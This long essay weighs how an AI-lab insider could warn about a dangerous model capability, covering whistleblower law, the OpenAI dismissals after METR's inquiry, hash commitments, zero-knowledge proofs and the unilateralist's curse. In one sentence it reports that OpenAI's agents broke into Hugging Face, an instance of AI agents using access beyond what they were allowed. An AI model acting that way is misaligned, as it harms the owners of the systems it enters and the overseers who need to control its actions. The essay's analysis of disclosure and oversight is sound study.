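According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, insiders can report to the European AI Office through an encrypted channel, and the office promises to say within 14 working days whether it can handle a case and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Three months would use up most of a four-month lead, although the office could act before it replied. On 2 August 2026, the directive's protection against retaliation began to cover such reports, and the office gained the power to demand documents, get access to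 models and order a lab to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

US federal law mainly helps with trade secrets. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that since 2016 a person can reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without being sued or prosecuted, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If Wexcombe has broken no law, Pell doesn't have this immunity. She could leave out the method, but Wexcombe might argue that even the capability's existence is a trade secret, because it is valuable as long as rivals don't know about it.

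The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill much of this gap. It would protect people who tell regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or their own managers that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of poor security that could let someone steal an advanced model. No contract could waive these rights.

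The bill has made little progress. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action since 15 May 2025, when the bill was introduced in the Senate and sent to a committee. In July 2026, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) were still suggesting amendments in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and warned that the bill could leave out evaluators contracted to test frontier models. As written, it bars an employer from punishing people it pays, but a lab may not be the one paying an evaluator's staff.

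| Law | Permitted recipients | Dangers covered | Is going to the press protected? | If the information is classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can act | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | No | Gives no permission to reveal it |
| New York's general law | Supervisors, then public bodies | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers | No | Gives no permission to reveal it |
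| EU directive with the AI Act | The employer and the authorities | Breaches of the AI Act | In limited cases | National secrecy rules still apply |
| US trade-secret immunity | Officials and lawyers, in confidence | Suspected breaches of law | No | Gives no permission to reveal it |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Theft risks, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to serious dangers | No | Would protect only lawful disclosures |

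The US government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a dangerous finding isn't automatically classified. The "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons is an exception. If a model worked out part of a bomb design, a tester could be holding restricted data, and the 2024 proposal lists fear of prosecution among the obstacles to reporting. The European Union's directive leaves national laws on classified information unchanged.

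Someone with an American security clearance has to use a channel cleared for the material, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. More lab employees will face this restriction if the NSA gets the clearance rule it is considering for cryptography work.

None of the American laws in the table protects Pell if she calls the equipment maker, or if she writes to an outside evaluator without Wexcombe's permission. There is a good reason to keep the lists of permitted recipients short. LawAI warned that a law protecting every disclosure would let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring their staff. Such a law could also protect people who published information that helped criminals or foreign governments copy a dangerous capability. But legislators could add a few vetted evaluators without protecting disclosures to everyone.

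### What insiders asked for, and what the labs promised

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The public had just learned that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between keeping shares they had already earned and remaining free to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms.

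The signatories asked labs for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with the right expertise. They accepted that employees should protect trade secrets and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They agreed to use an adequate process first where one existed. If none existed, or it had failed, they wanted labs not to punish people for publicly sharing confidential information about risks.

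On this view, an employee has a duty to the lab to keep a danger secret only while there is a reasonable alternative to publishing. It can be hard to tell when that alternative has failed. If an evaluator looks into Pell's claim and honestly disagrees with her, she may feel that the process has failed even though it worked. If several employees are in her position, the unilateralist's curse also applies to deciding whether the process has failed.

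OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised it for giving few specific guarantees and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Anthropic published its policy in December 2025. In 2024 it had promised to give staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its safety rules and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

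Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, which campaigns for such policies. He wants labs to go further and publish how many reports they receive and the outcome of each. SB 53 now requires large labs to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update the reporter monthly. The labs must also share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director whom a report accuses.

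An internal report carries the least information hazard because the information stays inside the lab. But Pell would be reporting to the people who have already decided to wait. A *Transformer* writer who has worked with many whistleblowers observed that almost all of them had tried an official channel before they approached the press. If that is typical, a lab that ignores internal reports makes a public disclosure more likely.

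Pell may first want to know whether her worry is reasonable. Koch's organisation runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without sharing confidential details. She could ask what test results would show that a model endangers industrial machinery, without revealing that she has such results. The answer would be general, and even a careful question can reveal something if the experts guess where it came from. She could tell a lawyer more, because the conversation would be privileged.

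### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 2 October, Tech Times UK had reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people and that some material may have gone to an outside safety organisation (*OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026).

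The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all safety researchers. Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts on 9 October in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what they had shared. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) quoted the company as calling what they had done a "significant breach of trust".

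Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company had given no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers feared that the affair had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

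Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI might have asked Korbak to talk to METR but forbidden him to send certain documents. It might also have enforced a vague rule more strictly against people who had become inconvenient. To find out, outsiders would need to see the messages, the written limits on each person's job, and how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material, but nobody has published all of that.

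There is no public evidence that anything the three shared reached an attacker. Balesni shared material about monitoring with other companies, which could in principle have helped a competitor, but that is a different concern from giving METR too much detail.

The case is discouraging for an insider like Pell. OpenAI had chosen METR and given it access, yet Korbak says he lost his job over how he dealt with METR. SB 53 wouldn't protect the conversation, because METR isn't a permitted recipient. An employee who had raised the same concern with a manager might have a claim, but only if the concern involved a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law.

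A lab and an evaluator could prevent some of these disputes by agreeing in advance which employees may talk to the evaluator, what they may share and who decides doubtful cases. The lab could also promise not to dismiss anyone over such a conversation until someone outside the company had reviewed the case.

### When a company calls embarrassing facts hazardous

OpenAI's word "sensitive" could describe a dangerous method, a commercial secret or an embarrassing email. A lab that wants to hide a mistake can say that publishing the information would help attackers, and outsiders can't check that claim without seeing the information.

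Governments have had the same temptation. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying it would reveal military secrets. The Supreme Court could have checked this claim by reading the report, but in 1953 it accepted the claim without doing so. When the report became public decades later, it described an engine fire and a failure to make required safety changes, and contained very little about secret equipment. An appeals court ruled in 2005 that the Air Force hadn't committed fraud, since officials in 1953 might honestly have thought the report was sensitive.

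California and New York have a modest safeguard against such claims. When a lab publishes the safety documents these states require, it may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, but neither law requires anyone to do so routinely. The rule also doesn't cover decisions to fire someone.

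An independent reviewer could separate the hazardous parts of a document from the embarrassing ones. Suppose Pell writes a memo that names the vulnerable equipment, gives the test procedure, and says managers ignored two written warnings because a large customer was about to sign a contract. Wexcombe declares the whole memo hazardous. A reviewer could withhold the procedure, send the equipment's name to its maker, and allow Pell to publish the sentence about the managers. Readers would learn that something worrying had happened without attackers learning where to look.

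The lab's earlier behaviour would also be useful evidence. If Wexcombe had let hundreds of employees read the memo before a journalist asked about it, the reviewer should doubt that the lab ever thought it very dangerous. The reviewer should also ask whom the lab has told. A company that believes a flaw in power-station equipment is too dangerous to publish has a strong reason to warn the equipment maker, and if it hasn't done so, it may be protecting only itself.

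The reviewer must be able to disagree with the lab without losing access or income. Companies kept partial control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, and similar control would limit what an evaluator could do about a disputed claim. A regulator could instead appoint the reviewer and set a deadline for the decision, so that a lab couldn't avoid a ruling by stalling, though the reviewer would be one more person who knows the secret.

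### When the recipients are the danger

Suppose each recipient of Pell's report has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. As in the earlier example, a leak would halve the four-month lead and raise the expected damage from $20 million to $180 million:

| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | $28m |
| 50 | 39% | $83m |
| 200 | 87% | $159m |

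If nobody told the engineers, the expected damage would be $500 million. So the risk of leaks is a good reason to leave out people who are only curious, but not people needed for the repairs. The table probably also overstates the danger of leaks, because it counts every leak as if it happened on the first day.

Some laws limit what officials can do with a report. California's SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. The attorney general may pass them to other parts of government, but must strongly consider the risks to public safety, cybersecurity, national security and trade secrets. The European Union bars authorities from using or disclosing reported trade secrets beyond what proper follow-up requires.

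These rules don't stop thieves. In January 2024 intruders got into a CISA system that held security assessments of chemical plants, although the agency found no evidence that they had taken the data. In a worse case, the NSA had kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years to exploit it, and in April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack code. A month later the WannaCry attack used the code to spread around the world and disrupt British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

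A government can also keep a warning secret but respond by racing to build the dangerous technology itself. In August 1939 Szilard, who had tried to stop physicists from publishing their work on fission, helped write a private letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter was an early step towards the American bomb programme, although its influence was limited. Roosevelt set up a committee that at first provided only a little money, and British calculations later did more to persuade the Americans that a bomb was practical. Germany never came close to building one, and Einstein said after the war that he would not have lifted a finger if he had known the Germans would fail.

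Pell has some choice about whom to warn and what to tell them. An outside evaluator doesn't have an army or sell a rival model, but it can't order anyone to repair a power station. CISA's job is defence, so it has less reason than the NSA to want the capability for itself. Pell could describe the threat to American power stations without revealing how Wexcombe trained the model. But officials would still learn that such a model was possible, and she couldn't stop CISA from telling the NSA.

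## Can a warning be proved without giving away the method?

Whoever Pell warns has to believe her. An engineer told only that an AI model can take control of his equipment may treat the message like other alarming emails. Her test procedure would persuade him, but it is also what an attacker would most want.

Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026, when it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. The flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objected that the model's 244-page safety document contained no list of the flaws and no false-alarm rate.

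People can also exaggerate vague hints as they repeat them. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) thought much of the early alarm about encryption came from a misreading of Scott Aaronson's remark about "bombshells".

### Hash commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a very different hash. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to recover a file from its SHA-256 hash, or to make two files with the same hash.

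Pell could use one to commit herself to a memo:

1. She writes the memo, adds a long random number at the end, and saves the file.
2. She computes the hash and posts it somewhere that records the date.
3. When the equipment is safe, she publishes the file.
4. Anyone can then hash the file. If the result matches her post, the file existed in exactly that form when she posted.

The random number stops people from finding the name by guessing. If Pell hashed only the equipment's name, and 500 types were on the market, anyone could hash all 500 names in under a second and see which one matched.

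A matching hash doesn't prove that the memo is true or that Pell wrote it. The hash also does little to convince anyone until people can read the file. And a dishonest person could post hashes of ten different predictions, then reveal only the one that came true.

Anthropic used hashes because more than 99 per cent of the flaws its model had found were still unpatched. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, described many of the flaws "in the abstract" and acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify. They posted hashes of their reports and working attacks, and promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of telling the people affected. They pointed out that a hash doesn't prove what a file contains, and that the file could be empty. Anthropic listed 15 hashes, covering web browsers, a phone's lock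 screen, cryptography libraries and other software.

By November this had grown into a public ledger of 7,349 hashes, on a page where Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws its models find. Each entry starts as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity after telling the software's maintainers, and names the program and the type of flaw only when the agreed period of secrecy ends. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, which makes it harder to drop failed claims quietly.

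The dates are less reliable. Anthropic takes them from its own records and says they can be earlier than the day it computed or posted the hash. An outsider who doubts them can rely only on an independent copy of the page.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Pell has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that the colours differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, swaps the balls or doesn't, and shows them again. Pell tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is confident that the colours differ, but still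 doesn't know which ball is red.

Computers can also prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. In an example from Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), someone adds two secret numbers and publishes the total, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. A reader can check the proof but can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

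Google used such a proof in March 2026. A quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much web traffic, and defenders want to know how large the computer would have to be. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, would be enough, about a twentieth of earlier estimates. After some preparation, such a machine could break a key in about nine minutes.

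Google's researchers had published their earlier attacks on another kind of encryption in full. This time they consulted the US government first and withheld the circuits, which are the detailed instructions for the quantum computer. But an estimate without evidence might have looked unscientific or needlessly scared people into abandoning a currency, so they used a zero-knowledge proof. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, urged other research teams to do the same.

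The proof concerned one calculation that the attack repeats many times and that makes up most of its computation. The team wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, tries it on about 9,000 random inputs, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and operations it uses. They then published a proof that they had a circuit that passed. The program derived the test inputs from a hash of the circuit itself, so the team could not simply pick easy ones. The proof revealed two features of the circuit's design, both common in earlier work. The nine-minute figure still depends on ordinary argument and on assumptions about future hardware.

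Two weeks later Trail of Bits, a security firm, forged a proof of a better result. The firm had found bugs in Google's checking program, one of which let a circuit perform the most resource-intensive type of operation without the program counting it. According to the forged proof, the circuit used none of these operations, and the proof passed Google's verification. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific result. Readers of such a proof have to trust the code instead of the physicists. Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published that code.

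### How long the secret lasted

Craig Gidney, who found the more efficient attack, did not expect the method to stay secret through the year. Four months before the proof, his team had published a paper on a different quantum algorithm that explained a key trick for making multiplication more efficient. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, made the connection and published similarly efficient circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), about two months after Google's announcement. By September, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reported that an open challenge had produced a circuit using fewer qubits and fewer resource-intensive operations than either Google's or Schrottenloher's.

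Gidney (2026) concluded in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that researchers should simply publish openly. He argued that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can make it much easier to find. A proof also reveals to criminals and spies whom to threaten for the method, a danger Bostrom would call a knowing-too-much hazard.

Google's proof did not give away the method, since Schrottenloher worked from the team's earlier papers. But a proof still discloses that a method exists, and it is unusually convincing evidence. Tarn, Wexcombe's rival in the earlier example, starts work once it puts the chance of success above about 41 per cent. A rumour might raise its estimate from 30 to 35 per cent, which would not be enough for it to start. A public proof strong enough to convince the equipment maker would probably convince Tarn as well.

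A two-month delay also matters less for a machine that may be years away than for a model that already works. The power-station repairs would take five months.

Pell could in principle prove that she knows a series of commands that takes over a simulated controller, without revealing them. But someone would first have to publish an accurate simulation, which would point attackers to the equipment. The proof would show only that the commands work. To prove that Wexcombe's model had found them, she would need a proof covering the model's computation, and such proofs already take a lot of time and computing power for much smaller programs.

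### Simpler ways to be believed

The easiest method is redaction, which means publishing a document with the hazardous parts removed. Carlini and colleagues did this for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart. They explained what an attacker could do with the flaw but not which program had it or how to trigger it.

A lab can also publish results without the methods behind them. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, whereas an earlier model did so only twice in several hundred attempts. Those counts show readers how much stronger the new model is without showing them how to attack Firefox. Readers also need the test conditions. The researchers noted in a footnote that the test left out some of the browser's main protections, and the figures would have been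 misleading without that note.

Some people will believe a capability exists only if they see it used. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, access to Mythos Preview. They could judge the model for themselves, but Anthropic chose them, and they might avoid criticising it for fear of losing access.

Wexcombe could arrange a stricter demonstration. The equipment maker's engineer would bring a controller she had chosen, so that the lab could not rig it. She would watch the model take it over, but she would not see the commands. She would have to leave the controller behind, because its records might contain the attack. Managed access, which Microsoft's researchers used for their protein-screening data, goes further by giving vetted people the details.

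People who can't attend a demonstration may accept the word of a third party. Anthropic hired six outside security firms to reproduce its models' findings. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. This partly answered the complaint made seven months earlier about false alarms. But the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidate findings, and they counted a flaw as real even if someone else had already reported it. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check.

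A third party who gives no details asks people to trust his judgement. According to Soghoian, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said after the December encryption warnings that his firm had been briefed and that the matter was serious. Prince has a reputation to lose, but the public could not tell how much he had seen. Anthropic and OpenAI included neither a hash nor a zero-knowledge proof in their joint statement. A hash would at least have let them show later what they had known by that day, without revealing the weaknesses.

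### What readers learn from the gaps

Even a carefully redacted document can give away the secret, because readers combine what it includes with what it leaves out. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because papers on fission had stopped appearing in scientific journals.

The NSA did not say which encryption methods were weak in its advisory of 2 December, but Valsorda (2026) named a likely family the same day in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. He maintains widely used encryption software and knew what the agency normally recommends. Because the NSA credited AI companies and mentioned no progress in quantum hardware, he inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers. The agency told owners to look for several methods, and its wording covered some of the most common ones without naming them. It did not flag another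 common family, which it accepted as a stopgap. It had also dropped an earlier objection to combining old and new methods, which he took as a sign of hurry.

Valsorda may be wrong. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the NSA usually recommends only one method from each broad family, so leaving one out does not mean it is insecure. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, also thought people were reading too much into the advisories. The labs' statement three days later neither confirmed nor ruled out Valsorda's guess. But even an uncertain guess can help an attacker if it gives them a good idea of where to look first.

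Details that look harmless separately can be revealing together. Suppose there are 40 types of power-station controller, and Pell publishes a memo with the name blacked out:

| What the memo still includes | Types that fit |
|---|---|
| It is a power-station controller | 40 |
| Many stations use it | 12 |
| Engineers can't update it without a shutdown | 5 |
| Its maker stopped selling it in 2015 | 2 |

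The length of the black bar might reveal which of the two it is. To check, Pell could give the redacted memo to a trusted engineer who doesn't know the answer and ask him to guess. She could also name ten types for owners to inspect, only one of which is vulnerable. Attackers would then have ten types to search, but engineers would waste most of their time on the other nine.

### What an insider can do alone

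Pell can manage some of these methods by herself, but the most convincing ones require the model, which Wexcombe controls.

| Method | Can Pell do it alone? | What Wexcombe could add |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a memo | Yes | A dated receipt |
| Redacted memo | Yes, at some legal risk | A check for leaks by people who know the method |
| Results without methods | Yes, but outsiders can't check them | The test records |
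| Zero-knowledge proof | Only of the flaw, with expert help and a public simulation | The attack and computing power |
| Witnessed demonstration | No | The model and a secure place to run it |
| Third party's statement | Only about her evidence and credibility | Access to the model |

Colleagues who know about the result could sign her warning. That would show that several insiders share her concern, though not that they are right. A 28 July copy of *Pacing the Frontier*'s signature list showed 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Anonymous signatures protect people's jobs but are less convincing unless someone trustworthy has checked who signed.

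Pell should split her memo into separate files before she hashes it. One could cover the capability, another the test procedure, and another the warnings that managers received. She could then reveal the file about the warnings while keeping the procedure secret. Keeping copies at home might break her contract, so she could ask a lawyer how to store them. If she also files the memo inside Wexcombe, she should ask for a signed receipt that includes the hashes, so that managers can't later claim she gave them a milder version.

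## How should an insider weigh a public warning?

Even if everyone believes Pell, a public warning could do more harm than good. She can say nothing, tell a few people who could act, or tell everyone. To compare these options, she has to estimate how much harm each would prevent and how much it would cause.

### Putting numbers on the choice

The expected value of a warning is:

(chance that it changes what people do × harm averted if it does) − harm from faster rivals − harm from misuse

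Silence is the baseline, so its value is zero. In the earlier example, if a warning gets the engineers to start repairs with their full four-month lead, it cuts the damage from $500 million to $20 million, averting $480 million.

The other numbers here are invented too. Pell thinks a private report to five people has a 60 per cent chance of getting repairs started. She puts the chance at 80 per cent for a public warning, because power companies would demand answers from the equipment maker.

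| Option | Chance that engineers act | Expected harm averted | Harm from faster rivals | Harm from misuse | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Restricted disclosure | 60% | $288m | $0 | $5m | $283m |
| Public warning | 80% | $384m | $40m | $128m | $216m |

The $40 million is for accidents if Tarn rushes out a similar model. The misuse figure for the public warning is based on the assumption that the warning halves the engineers' lead, which adds $160 million of damage if the engineers are using that time. The $5 million is for a possible leak by one of the five private recipients.

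Whether a public or a private warning is better depends on how likely the private recipients are to act. If that chance is below about 46 per cent, the public warning is better, even though the danger is the same.

The harm from speeding up rivals is harder to estimate, because one very large accident could outweigh everything else. Silence would be better than a public warning if the news raised the chance of a $50 billion accident at Tarn by just over half a percentage point. Judging by race models, publicity could also make such an accident less likely, depending on how far apart the labs are in the race.

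Pell can also try the private route first, giving the recipients a month and going public if they do nothing. The delay would reduce the value of the public warning from $216 million to $164 million, since three months of the lead would be left and publicity would halve that. But there is a good chance she would never need to go public. This plan is worth about $349 million, more than either route alone.

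With these numbers, reporting privately first is better than going public at once if the recipients are more than about 17 per cent likely to act. If the lead were only two months, the threshold would be about 25 per cent. This assumes that Pell can tell within a month whether anyone has acted, and that a public warning would still have an 80 per cent chance of working after a private one had failed. The second assumption is optimistic, because some of the same people would have to change their minds.

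### The most optimistic person decides

Several of Pell's colleagues could make the same calculation and get different answers. Suppose a public warning would do more harm than good, and each of five insiders independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, so there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one discloses. With 20 insiders, the chance of at least one disclosure is 88 per cent.

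When anyone in a group can act alone, the person with the highest estimate of the benefits decides for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse and compares it to a problem in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the person who most overestimated what the item was worth. Nobody has to be selfish or reckless for this to happen. In the paper's model, everyone wants what is best for the world, and people are as likely to guess too low as too high.

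One of their examples is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium might make an enormously powerful explosion. He first vowed to tell no one, but when war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

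The curse also applies to vetoes. If a lab's warning needs approval from five managers, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a useful warning too dangerous, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one blocks it. A lab where many people can leak and many can veto may therefore leak harmful information while its official process blocks useful warnings.

### Ways to lift the curse

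Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They described several ways to follow it.

The most obvious option is for the insiders to share their evidence and reasoning. If Pell's colleague knows that the equipment maker has already started repairs, telling Pell could settle the matter. But insiders may still disagree after a full discussion, and they may not know who else has the information. Their disagreement may also be about whether to share it at all.

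Pell could instead correct her estimate without talking to anyone. She would ask what a warning is probably worth if she is the most optimistic of the people who could give it. Sensible bidders do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth.

In the paper's example, actions are as likely to be harmful as helpful, and people's errors in estimating an action's value are typically as large as the differences in value between actions. If that typical size is 1, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimate is above zero. If two people could each act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four people, above 1. If the typical size for Pell is $200 million and four insiders could go public, her $216 million estimate is just above the $200 million she needs. With a larger group, she would need a higher estimate.

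The insiders could also agree to follow the group's decision, even if some of them still think it is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues summed this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group could follow an existing law or custom, or hold a majority vote. In the example with five insiders, a majority would wrongly choose disclosure less than 1 per cent of the time. If a vote is impossible, each person can imagine one and disclose only if most of the others would probably agree.

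Biologists did something like this in 1974, when many of them paused research that combined DNA from different organisms. They waited until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 had agreed on safety guidelines.

### Does the argument fit an AI lab?

The curse is a reason for caution only if people are otherwise free to act on their judgement. Lab employees may not be, since speaking out can cost them their jobs or shares. Suppose that only one in 20 of the insiders who favour disclosure would take such a risk. The table shows the chance of disclosure with five insiders, each of whom judges correctly 90 per cent of the time:

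| How the group decides | If disclosure would be harmful | If disclosure would be helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who favours disclosure goes ahead | 41% | Almost 100% |
| Majority vote | 1% | 99% |
| Only one in 20 of those who favour disclosure dares | 2.5% | 21% |

In the last case, fear nearly eliminates the unilateralist's curse, but it also prevents four out of five useful warnings. Telling these insiders to be more cautious would prevent even more. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that conformity would do harm in a group already too reluctant to act alone.

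Bostrom and colleagues also discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their paper's concession about history to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. It may be right about the famous cases, but Bostrom and colleagues had already cautioned that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A leak that helped an attacker might never become public.

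The 41 per cent figure also assumes that the insiders make mistakes independently. Pell's colleagues have read the same test results, listened to the same managers and perhaps received shares in the same company. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong disclosure would be 10 per cent however many of them there were. If they made the same mistakes half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance would be about 25 per cent for five people.

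Shared mistakes also weaken the remedies. A vote protects a group only if its members make different mistakes, so 20 shareholders who oppose a warning may provide little more evidence than one. Bostrom and colleagues considered giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect. For Pell, that would include people who depend on the power stations. She can't poll them without revealing the danger, but she can consider what they would want if they knew about it.

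Secrecy can also stop colleagues from pooling what they know. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a 2026 post by someone who works at METR, describes how this affected the evaluator's *Frontier Risk Report*. For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the information companies had provided. One employee spent three weeks testing a lab's safeguards from the inside and had to avoid giving anything away in meetings with his manager. When the group could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations it had missed.

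Pell's estimate could have similar gaps. She may not know that another team has already warned the equipment maker, or that a second model has the same ability. She would do better to compare notes with one colleague who already has access before she applies a stricter threshold to her own estimate.

### The case for openness

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy about the most powerful AI would be far more dangerous than openness. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system at least as good as the best humans at every mental task.

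Kokotajlo guessed that labs typically announce a new capability three to nine months after reaching it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer while using it to build even better systems. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of those people's concerns to take seriously. Hardly anyone outside would be able to spot that group's mistakes, and its members would have enormous power over everyone else even if they made none.

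He had once opposed openness because he thought it would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he believed that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would find out even if the American public did not. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project had stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

In terms of the formula, Kokotajlo thinks the harm from faster rivals is close to zero and the harm averted is huge. The first claim is plausible for AGI, which the leading labs are already trying to build. It is much weaker for a capability like Wexcombe's, because Tarn had decided that capability wasn't worth pursuing.

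Kokotajlo proposed that labs reveal their best internal test results, explain publicly why they think their models are safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. Employees could criticise the safety arguments online without asking permission. Labs would keep the weights secret so that terrorists couldn't run the models. He accepted that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thought labs and officials would exaggerate this drawback.

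He had already suggested a narrower version with Dean Ball, a policy analyst, in Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). The two disagreed about a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, but both wanted the public to know more. They proposed that a lab tell the public when it first sees a major new capability, without saying how it produced the capability. A government institute could make the announcement and keep the lab's name secret. They also called for legal protection for whistleblowers, and for labs to publish their safety arguments and the goals they train models to follow, redacted where necessary.

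An automatic rule of this kind would largely remove the unilateralist's curse, because the labs would agree on the threshold before anyone had a particular secret to reveal. Rivals would also learn less about who is ahead than they would from a leak, though with so few leading labs they could often guess.

In 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, went much further. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would make nearly all AI research public immediately, including algorithms and code, but keep the weights secure. The group very roughly estimated that about 67 per cent of progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects, compared with 14 per cent under the strictest secrecy it considered. It accepted the extra leakage because it feared bad regulation more than secret projects. Labs would also have less reason to race for a better algorithm if they had to share it at once.

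However, the plan depends on a deal in which the United States and China check each other's data centres and limit the speed of development. An insider who published Wexcombe's methods today would help secret projects without putting any of those controls in place.

### The case for caution

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* gives the main argument against openness. If every lab has the same algorithms and code, the leader has less of an advantage and may be unable to pause without losing its place. A lab that needs six months to add safety controls to a finished system can do the work and stay ahead if its lead is one year, but a less careful rival will overtake it if its lead is one month. The same problem arises if the controls make the system slower or less capable.

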